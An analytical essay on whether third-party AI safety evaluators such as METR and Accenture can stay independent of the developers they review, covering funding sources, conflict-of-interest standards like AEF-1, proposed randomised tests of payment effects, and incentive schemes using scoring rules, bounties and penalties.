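Seeing some critical reports also does little to distinguish candid evaluators from timid ones. Suppose evaluators find ten serious problems in a year. If they are candid and report each one with 90% probability, readers are almost certain to see at least one critical report. If they are timid and the probability is only 30%, readers still have a 97% chance of seeing one. Readers could learn more from the number of critical reports, which would average nine in the first case and three in the second. But candid evaluators who found only three or four serious problems could also produce three critical reports, so readers would need to know how many problems the evaluators found.

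The pollution audits in Gujarat show that published criticism can be misleading evidence of an auditor's independence. Auditors hired by the plants reported some violations of the limit on airborne particles, and those reports could have been used to answer doubts about their independence. But the back-checks implied that they had reported at most about one violation in eight, which their reports alone could not have revealed.

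Most of the important questions in AI assessments have no such second set of readings. By November 2026, METR had published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, beginning with *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In at least three of the five, METR criticised part of Anthropic's case but agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low or very low. The simplest explanation is that the risk was low, but an evaluator that wanted to keep its access would also have a reason to write such reports, because criticising an argument harms the developer much less than rejecting its conclusion. A published review concluding that a finished model was too dangerous to release would be stronger evidence of candour. Apollo's advice on Opus 4 came closest, but Anthropic still had time to change the model.

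The sample is also unrepresentative. Nearly all these cases involve Anthropic, which invited the evaluators and let them publish. A developer that expects harsh findings can refuse to invite anyone, which leaves no evidence of whether evaluators would have reported those findings. If companies with better safety practices are more willing to invite critics, the published reports may make the whole industry look safer than it is. The reports may also make evaluators look more candid than they would be with a more hostile developer.

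Because METR, the most prominent critic, is unpaid, we can learn little from its record about evaluators that take fees. Refusing fees also doesn't guarantee that METR is independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if it had to follow the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit someone they have lived with or dated. These ties are a reason to discount METR's favourable findings somewhat, but friendship is a less likely explanation for its unfavourable ones.

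Finding a paid evaluator to compare with METR is difficult. Some of OpenAI's outside assessors decline its fee, so readers can't tell whether an assessor named in a safety document was paid. This makes it hard to identify even one report from 2026, critical or favourable, by an evaluator that the developer clearly paid. Anthropic has said it will fund Accenture's work, so Accenture's reports will be easier to classify, but one evaluator's reports won't show what it would have written without the money.

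### A test that would isolate payment

Comparing METR's reports with Accenture's wouldn't isolate the effect of payment, because the two organisations differ in many other ways. METR has donors and a reputation built on assessing dangerous capabilities, while Accenture sells services that use Claude. Comparing OpenAI's paid assessors with those who declined a fee has a similar problem, because people who turn down money to protect their independence may be more outspoken anyway.

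A better test would randomly assign each reviewer to a payer, either the developer or an independent fund. Researchers could recruit reviewers willing to work for either one and give them safety arguments with planted faults, such as a survey that counts a missing answer as a "no" or a question whose lowest option is "less than 50%". Every reviewer would get the same fee, material, time and right to publish. The payer would also decide whom to hire for the next review. The researchers could then measure what share of the planted faults each group reported and how serious each group said they were.

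If the reviewers paid by the developer reported fewer faults than those paid by the fund, the cause could be gratitude for the fee or hope of another one. To separate the two, the developer could pay a third group of reviewers, with a lottery deciding who got the next contract. If this group reported as many faults as the reviewers paid by the fund, the problem would be the developer's control over rehiring, and a developer could safely go on paying as long as somebody else chose the reviewers.

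Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers paid by the fund report a given fault 80% of the time and those paid by the developer report it 60% of the time. Each group would need about 80 independent reviews to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the developer-paid reviewers reported the fault 70% of the time, each group would need about 290. In a field with a few dozen experts, each expert would have to review several arguments, and those who found one planted fault might guess that they were in an experiment. Less experienced researchers could take part instead, though they might have less to lose by offending a developer.

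A cheaper option, though it would give weaker evidence, would be to study an evaluator that changes how it charges, as economists did with Standard & Poor's change in the 1970s. If one evaluator began charging developers while a rival that assessed the same models did not, researchers could check whether the first evaluator's verdicts became more favourable relative to the rival's. But the evaluator would have chosen when to switch, so something else might have changed at the same time.

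Neither test would provide much evidence about METR unless it also covered access to models. To test whether an unpaid evaluator softens its reports to keep working with a developer, the researchers could offer further access to an unreleased model as the reward instead of another fee. The developer would decide who got that access in one group, and a lottery would decide in the other.

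## Who else could pay and appoint the reviewers

A developer that hires a reviewer both chooses and pays her, but someone else could do either. The main alternatives differ in which outside gains they remove and who gets influence over her. None of them stops her from hoping for a job at the developer or liking the people who work there.

| Source of money | Outside gain it removes | What it leaves | Who gains influence |
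|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | Repeat fees from one developer | Access; other business with the developer | The fund's managers, and the developers as a group |
| Government levy | Repeat fees, and the fear that developers will stop contributing | Access, unless the law guarantees it; other business | Politicians and officials |
| Philanthropy | All fees from developers | Access; free use of models | Donors |
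| Insurers | Fees from the developer | Access; the insurer's wish to keep the developer as a customer | Insurers |
| Developer, with a random draw of reviewers | The hope that the developer will choose her again | Access; other business | Whoever keeps the list of reviewers |

### Pools, levies and donors

A July 2025 article in Tech Policy Press proposed a pooled fund. Each leading developer would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time. An independent non-profit would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period with one company. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

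A developer that disliked a report could still leave the fund, but people would notice, whereas a developer that hires its own reviewers can quietly replace a strict one next time. The fund offers less protection when all the developers want the same thing. If they would all like milder reviews, managers who depend on their contributions have a reason to choose milder reviewers. Established developers might also agree on requirements that a smaller competitor couldn't afford.

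A compulsory levy would stop developers from leaving, but it would give the government more influence. A government that wants its country's developers to stay ahead of foreign rivals may prefer reassuring reviews, and one in a dispute with a developer may prefer alarming ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. It warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, and gives this as one reason for having private auditors conduct the audits. But a president who can pressure an agency might also pressure the clearinghouse. Developers would also opt in to the fees that fund the system, so a developer that expected harsh findings could presumably stay out.

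Governments can influence reviews without paying for them, by deciding who counts as independent. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to undergo outside evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop report on what those qualifications should be. If the requirements are too loose, a developer can meet its obligation by choosing a friendly reviewer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

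Donations let an evaluator refuse developers' fees, as METR does, but much of the money in the field comes from people with ties to AI companies. According to The Decoder, AVERI, an institute Miles Brundage founded to promote outside audits, raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. Brundage says these donors know where the problems are and want more accountability. That may well be true, but employees often own shares in their company, so they can also want its share price to rise.

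### Insurers and random draws

Insurers have a better reason than most payers to want the truth, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. For example, after a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It became the first of the TÜV inspection organisations.

An insurer cares only about the losses it covers. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster that would cost $100 billion, and the developer's policy pays at most $500 million. A $1 million review that led the developer to halve the risk would save society $50 million on average but save the insurer only $250,000, so the insurer wouldn't pay for it. Insurers may also exclude AI risks altogether, and then they have no reason to commission reviews.

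The developer also chooses its insurer, and may prefer one that asks fewer questions. An insurer that used lenient reviewers would soon lose money on claims if harms were frequent, but if they were rare, it could collect premiums for many years before learning that the reviews were too lenient.

If reviewers are drawn at random from a list, the developer can still pay them, because their income no longer depends on its opinion of them. The Gujarat trial shows that this can work alongside other measures. The danger is that the developer influences who is on the list. Suppose ten honest reviewers would put a risk at 3%, 6%, 9% and so on up to 30%. A reviewer drawn at random would report 16.5% on average. If the developer could reject five of them for "security reasons" and chose the five with the highest estimates, the average would fall to 9%.

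### Rules for who may audit

Brundage and colleagues discuss most of these sources of money but recommend none of them, because there is little evidence about which works best. They wanted research on alternatives to start urgently and to show progress by the end of 2026. Until then, they would rely mainly on rules about who may audit whom:

- Lead auditors may not own shares in the developer, and everyone else on the team must disclose any they hold.
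- An audit firm may not depend on one client for a large part of its revenue, or mix audits with consulting.
- People who move between developers and auditors, in either direction, must wait before working on an audit.
- An oversight body, like the one that supervises the auditors of listed US companies, can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

The revenue rule would be hard to satisfy. In other fields, the limit on fees from one client is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's total. An evaluator whose clients all pay the same needs at least seven clients to stay below 15% and at least 11 to stay below 10%, and there aren't that many leading developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators could take on work outside frontier AI. The second option makes an evaluator less dependent on each developer, but it takes scarce experts away from the riskiest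 models.

The waiting period would also exclude many of the people who understand these models best, because they have recently worked for a developer. Brundage and colleagues would let them work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question while someone else led the audit. They also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

The paper's contributors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the work better than almost anyone, but the rules would also apply to their employers.

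### The evaluators' own standard

Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems, according to Transluce's *Governance*. On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, the Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter on how developers should treat embedded evaluators. More than 200 people have signed it, including the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

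The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. Developers should not own or govern an evaluator or do other significant business with it, and no payment or other reward should depend on what it finds. Each developer should embed several organisations and let them say where they disagree. Evaluators should have the access of a highly privileged employee and be able to talk to staff privately. Their funding should also be secure even if they reach unflattering conclusions, though the letter doesn't specify where it would come from.

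Accenture would fail the test on other business because it sells services that use Claude. Transluce itself accepted less than the letter asks for. Two months after the letter was published, it agreed to a pilot at OpenAI with access that it says isn't comparable to an employee's. Limited access is understandable in a pilot, and Transluce disclosed the limits. But if Transluce, which chairs the Forum, can't get the Forum's minimum conditions, a smaller evaluator probably can't either.

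The letter cites AEF-1, a standard the Forum published in December 2025, as an example of terms that developers and evaluators could adopt. Under AEF-1, the developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest. METR used the standard's checklist for its *Frontier Risk Report*.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks such rules create an appearance of independence without much substance. His 2026 paper *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* maps the links between AI companies, charities and members of the Forum. He finds that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support evaluators, and that staff move freely between all three. He proposes judging these links by METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially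 less.

People involved in the Forum replied by pointing him to AEF-1, and he responded with a second article. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects to several gaps:

- **Past employment.** The checklist asks whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so someone who left last month can answer "no". The journal *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months.
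- **Job offers.** The same question misses an evaluator who is negotiating for a job with the developer.
- **Relatives.** An evaluator could give shares to a sister who works for the developer, and no specific question on the checklist would reveal it.
- **Future access.** An evaluator may write a favourable report because she wants the developer to invite her back.
- **Donors.** The people who fund an evaluator can own stakes in AI companies without the evaluator having to disclose them.

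He also notes that AEF-1 doesn't expressly forbid a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. The standard would require Goodfire to disclose any stake that Anthropic still holds, but wouldn't prevent Goodfire from working there. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

AEF-1 also includes a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which narrows some of these gaps. METR answered "no" to the checklist question despite its employee's job offer from Anthropic, but disclosed the offer anyway. A scrupulous evaluator would disclose such an offer under almost any standard. A checklist is most useful with an evaluator who would rather say nothing, and this one would let such an evaluator leave the offer out. Adding questions about the past four years, pending offers and siblings would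 be easy. However, disclosing that an evaluator wants future access would not reduce the temptation it creates.

### The case against METR

Gyges goes further and argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges thinks the free tokens METR accepts from developers are worth millions of dollars. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss a government supervisor.

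Gyges also traces METR's funding. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which received money from the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at RAND, a research organisation. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof. METR could probably manage without the grant, since the funding commitments it reported in August were about seven times as large.

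METR's disclosures support part of this criticism. Two weeks before Gyges's article, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's draft before METR approved the final text. Anthropic also supplied most of the evidence, in the form of benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

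Gyges's argument doesn't show that METR's conclusions are wrong. In November, METR said Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold. An evaluator that simply wanted to please its friends would not choose to publish that. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. That would be cheap, and readers would learn more from it than from either side's assurances. Neither the review nor a different source of funding would prevent Anthropic from ending METR's access. To protect its access, an evaluator would need a contract or law that Anthropic couldn't cancel alone.

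### Paying for accuracy without paying for good news

The Forum's ban on pay that depends on findings is meant to stop developers from paying more for favorable ones. It would also forbid scoring rules, bounties and Gujarat's accuracy bonus, as would Apollo Research's similar rule.

What matters is whether a reviewer can earn more by reporting something she doesn't believe:

| Payment | Does it depend on her findings? | Can she earn more from it by misreporting? |
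|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | No | No, though she loses nothing either |
| Bonus if the model passes | Yes | Yes, by flattering the developer |
| Proper scoring rule, with an outsider settling the outcome | Yes | No |
| Bounty for a flaw that someone else reproduces | Yes | No, if the checks are good |
| Peer prediction | Yes | Yes, if her colleagues flatter too |
| Accuracy bonus that the developer judges | Yes | Yes, by saying what the developer already thinks |

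A narrower ban could permit only the scoring rule and the bounty. Pay could depend on a report only through a formula that the payer published in advance, using evidence from someone whom neither the reviewer nor the developer controls. The reviewer would have to earn the most on average by honestly reporting what she believed, whatever that was and whether or not other reviewers were honest.

Even then, her pay would depend partly on what she found. Under the quadratic rule with k = $10,000, an honest reviewer who believes the risk of a jailbreak is 1% expects $9,901, while one who believes it is 50% expects $7,500. Neither gains by changing her report, but both would rather review a model whose safeguards are clearly strong or clearly weak. A reviewer might therefore avoid the models whose risk is uncertain, which most need attention. The payer can reduce this problem by assigning the models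 itself.

The payer should also use different people to search for flaws under a bounty and to judge whether the model is safe overall. A person who earns $25,000 for a jailbreak and nothing for failing to find one has a strong incentive to keep looking, which is useful. But if she also had to judge overall safety, she might give too much weight to the flaws she was paid for finding.

The best argument for the Forum's broader ban is that anyone can check compliance by looking at whether a contract makes pay depend on findings. Under the narrower ban, a developer could call a payment an "accuracy bonus", and only a specialist reading the formula would notice that it favoured low estimates. A total ban therefore seems sensible while developers write the contracts, and an exception for pay based on accuracy makes more sense once an independent body pays the reviewers.

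Nobody seems close to using such an exception. The terms OpenAI published for its outside testers, and the agreements OpenAI, Anthropic and their evaluators have announced since, describe fixed fees, other funding or free access. None mentions paying a human reviewer by a proper scoring rule or by comparing her report with her peers' reports. The closest existing practice is the bug bounty.

### A complete scheme

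These arrangements can be combined. Suppose several developers pay into a pool run by an independent body. The body has a list of 12 people for biological risks, including the virologist. It excludes three of the others because they own shares in the developer under review, do other business with it or are discussing a job there, then draws the virologist's name from the remaining nine. The body sets the questions, pays her a fixed $80,000 and announces the date it will publish her conclusions.

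Her report contains ten claims that another laboratory can check, such as whether the model corrects a particular faulty protocol. After she submits it, the body picks two of the ten at random and pays a second laboratory, which hasn't seen her results, to repeat that part of the work. If either claim was false, she pays a penalty.

Suppose one claim will decide whether the developer can release the model, and a false answer to it is worth $200,000 to her. If the body has a one-in-five chance of checking that claim, the penalty has to exceed $200,000 ÷ 0.2, or $1 million.

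That assumes the second laboratory is always right. If it catches a false claim 80% of the time and wrongly rejects a true one 5% of the time, lying raises her chance of a penalty by only 15 percentage points (a fifth of the difference between 80% and 5%). The penalty then has to exceed $1.33 million. An honest reviewer has two claims checked, so she has nearly a 10% chance of being wrongly penalized at least once. On average, these mistakes would cost her about $133,000, more than her fee.

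No individual could accept those terms, and an evaluator with 20 employees might not survive one mistake. Accenture could afford the penalty, but a large company with other business at stake may also gain much more from flattering the developer. If a favourable report were worth $10 million to it, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million even with perfect checks. A reviewer whose insurer pays the penalty has less reason to fear it, so insurance wouldn't solve the problem.

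The body can do much better by reducing the outside gain first. Suppose $150,000 of the $200,000 comes from repeat contracts and other work for the developer. The random draw and the ban on other business remove that part, leaving $50,000 from things like a possible job. The body can also check the decisive claim every time and the others only occasionally. Lying about the decisive claim then raises the reviewer's chance of a penalty by 75 percentage points, so a penalty of about $67,000 is enough. The body can hold back that much of her fee until the second laboratory has finished, so she never has to find the money herself. Mistakes would cost an honest reviewer about $3,300 on average, which the body could add to the fee.

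If a place on the list is valuable, the threat of losing it can replace part of the penalty. A reviewer who earns $20,000 a year more from the list than she could elsewhere would lose $200,000 over ten years if she were removed. The threat won't deter someone who plans to join the developer next month, so the scheme also needs a waiting period before reviewers can take a job there.

The penalty has to apply to false alarms as well as false reassurance. Otherwise, a cautious reviewer would protect herself by exaggerating dangers. The body also has to settle each test's details beforehand, or it will punish reviewers for honest disagreements about method.

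The money would be easy to find, but qualified reviewers are scarce. Twenty model reviews a year, each with two reviewers and another $80,000 for checks, would cost $4.8 million, about half the smallest company contribution under the plan in Tech Policy Press. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety assessments of frontier AI. Far fewer can judge any particular danger, so the virologist may know everyone who could check her work.

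For claims that nobody can check, the reviewer gets only the flat fee. The appointing body could draw two or three reviewers for these questions and publish all their answers. Readers would then see how much the experts disagree, and the developer couldn't hide the most worried reviewer's answer.

Even if her conclusions must be published, readers may not see the evidence for them. Much of what Anthropic redacted from METR's October assessment had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion. The Forum's letter would allow redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or customers' privacy. The body could also ask a second reviewer to check the redactions, as METR did for Anthropic's sabotage report.

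The developer still controls access to the model. Brundage and colleagues think that auditors should assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, and the body could publish every refusal. That gives a developer that has joined a reason to cooperate, but a developer can decline to join. The plants in Gujarat couldn't decline, because the state required them to submit an audit.
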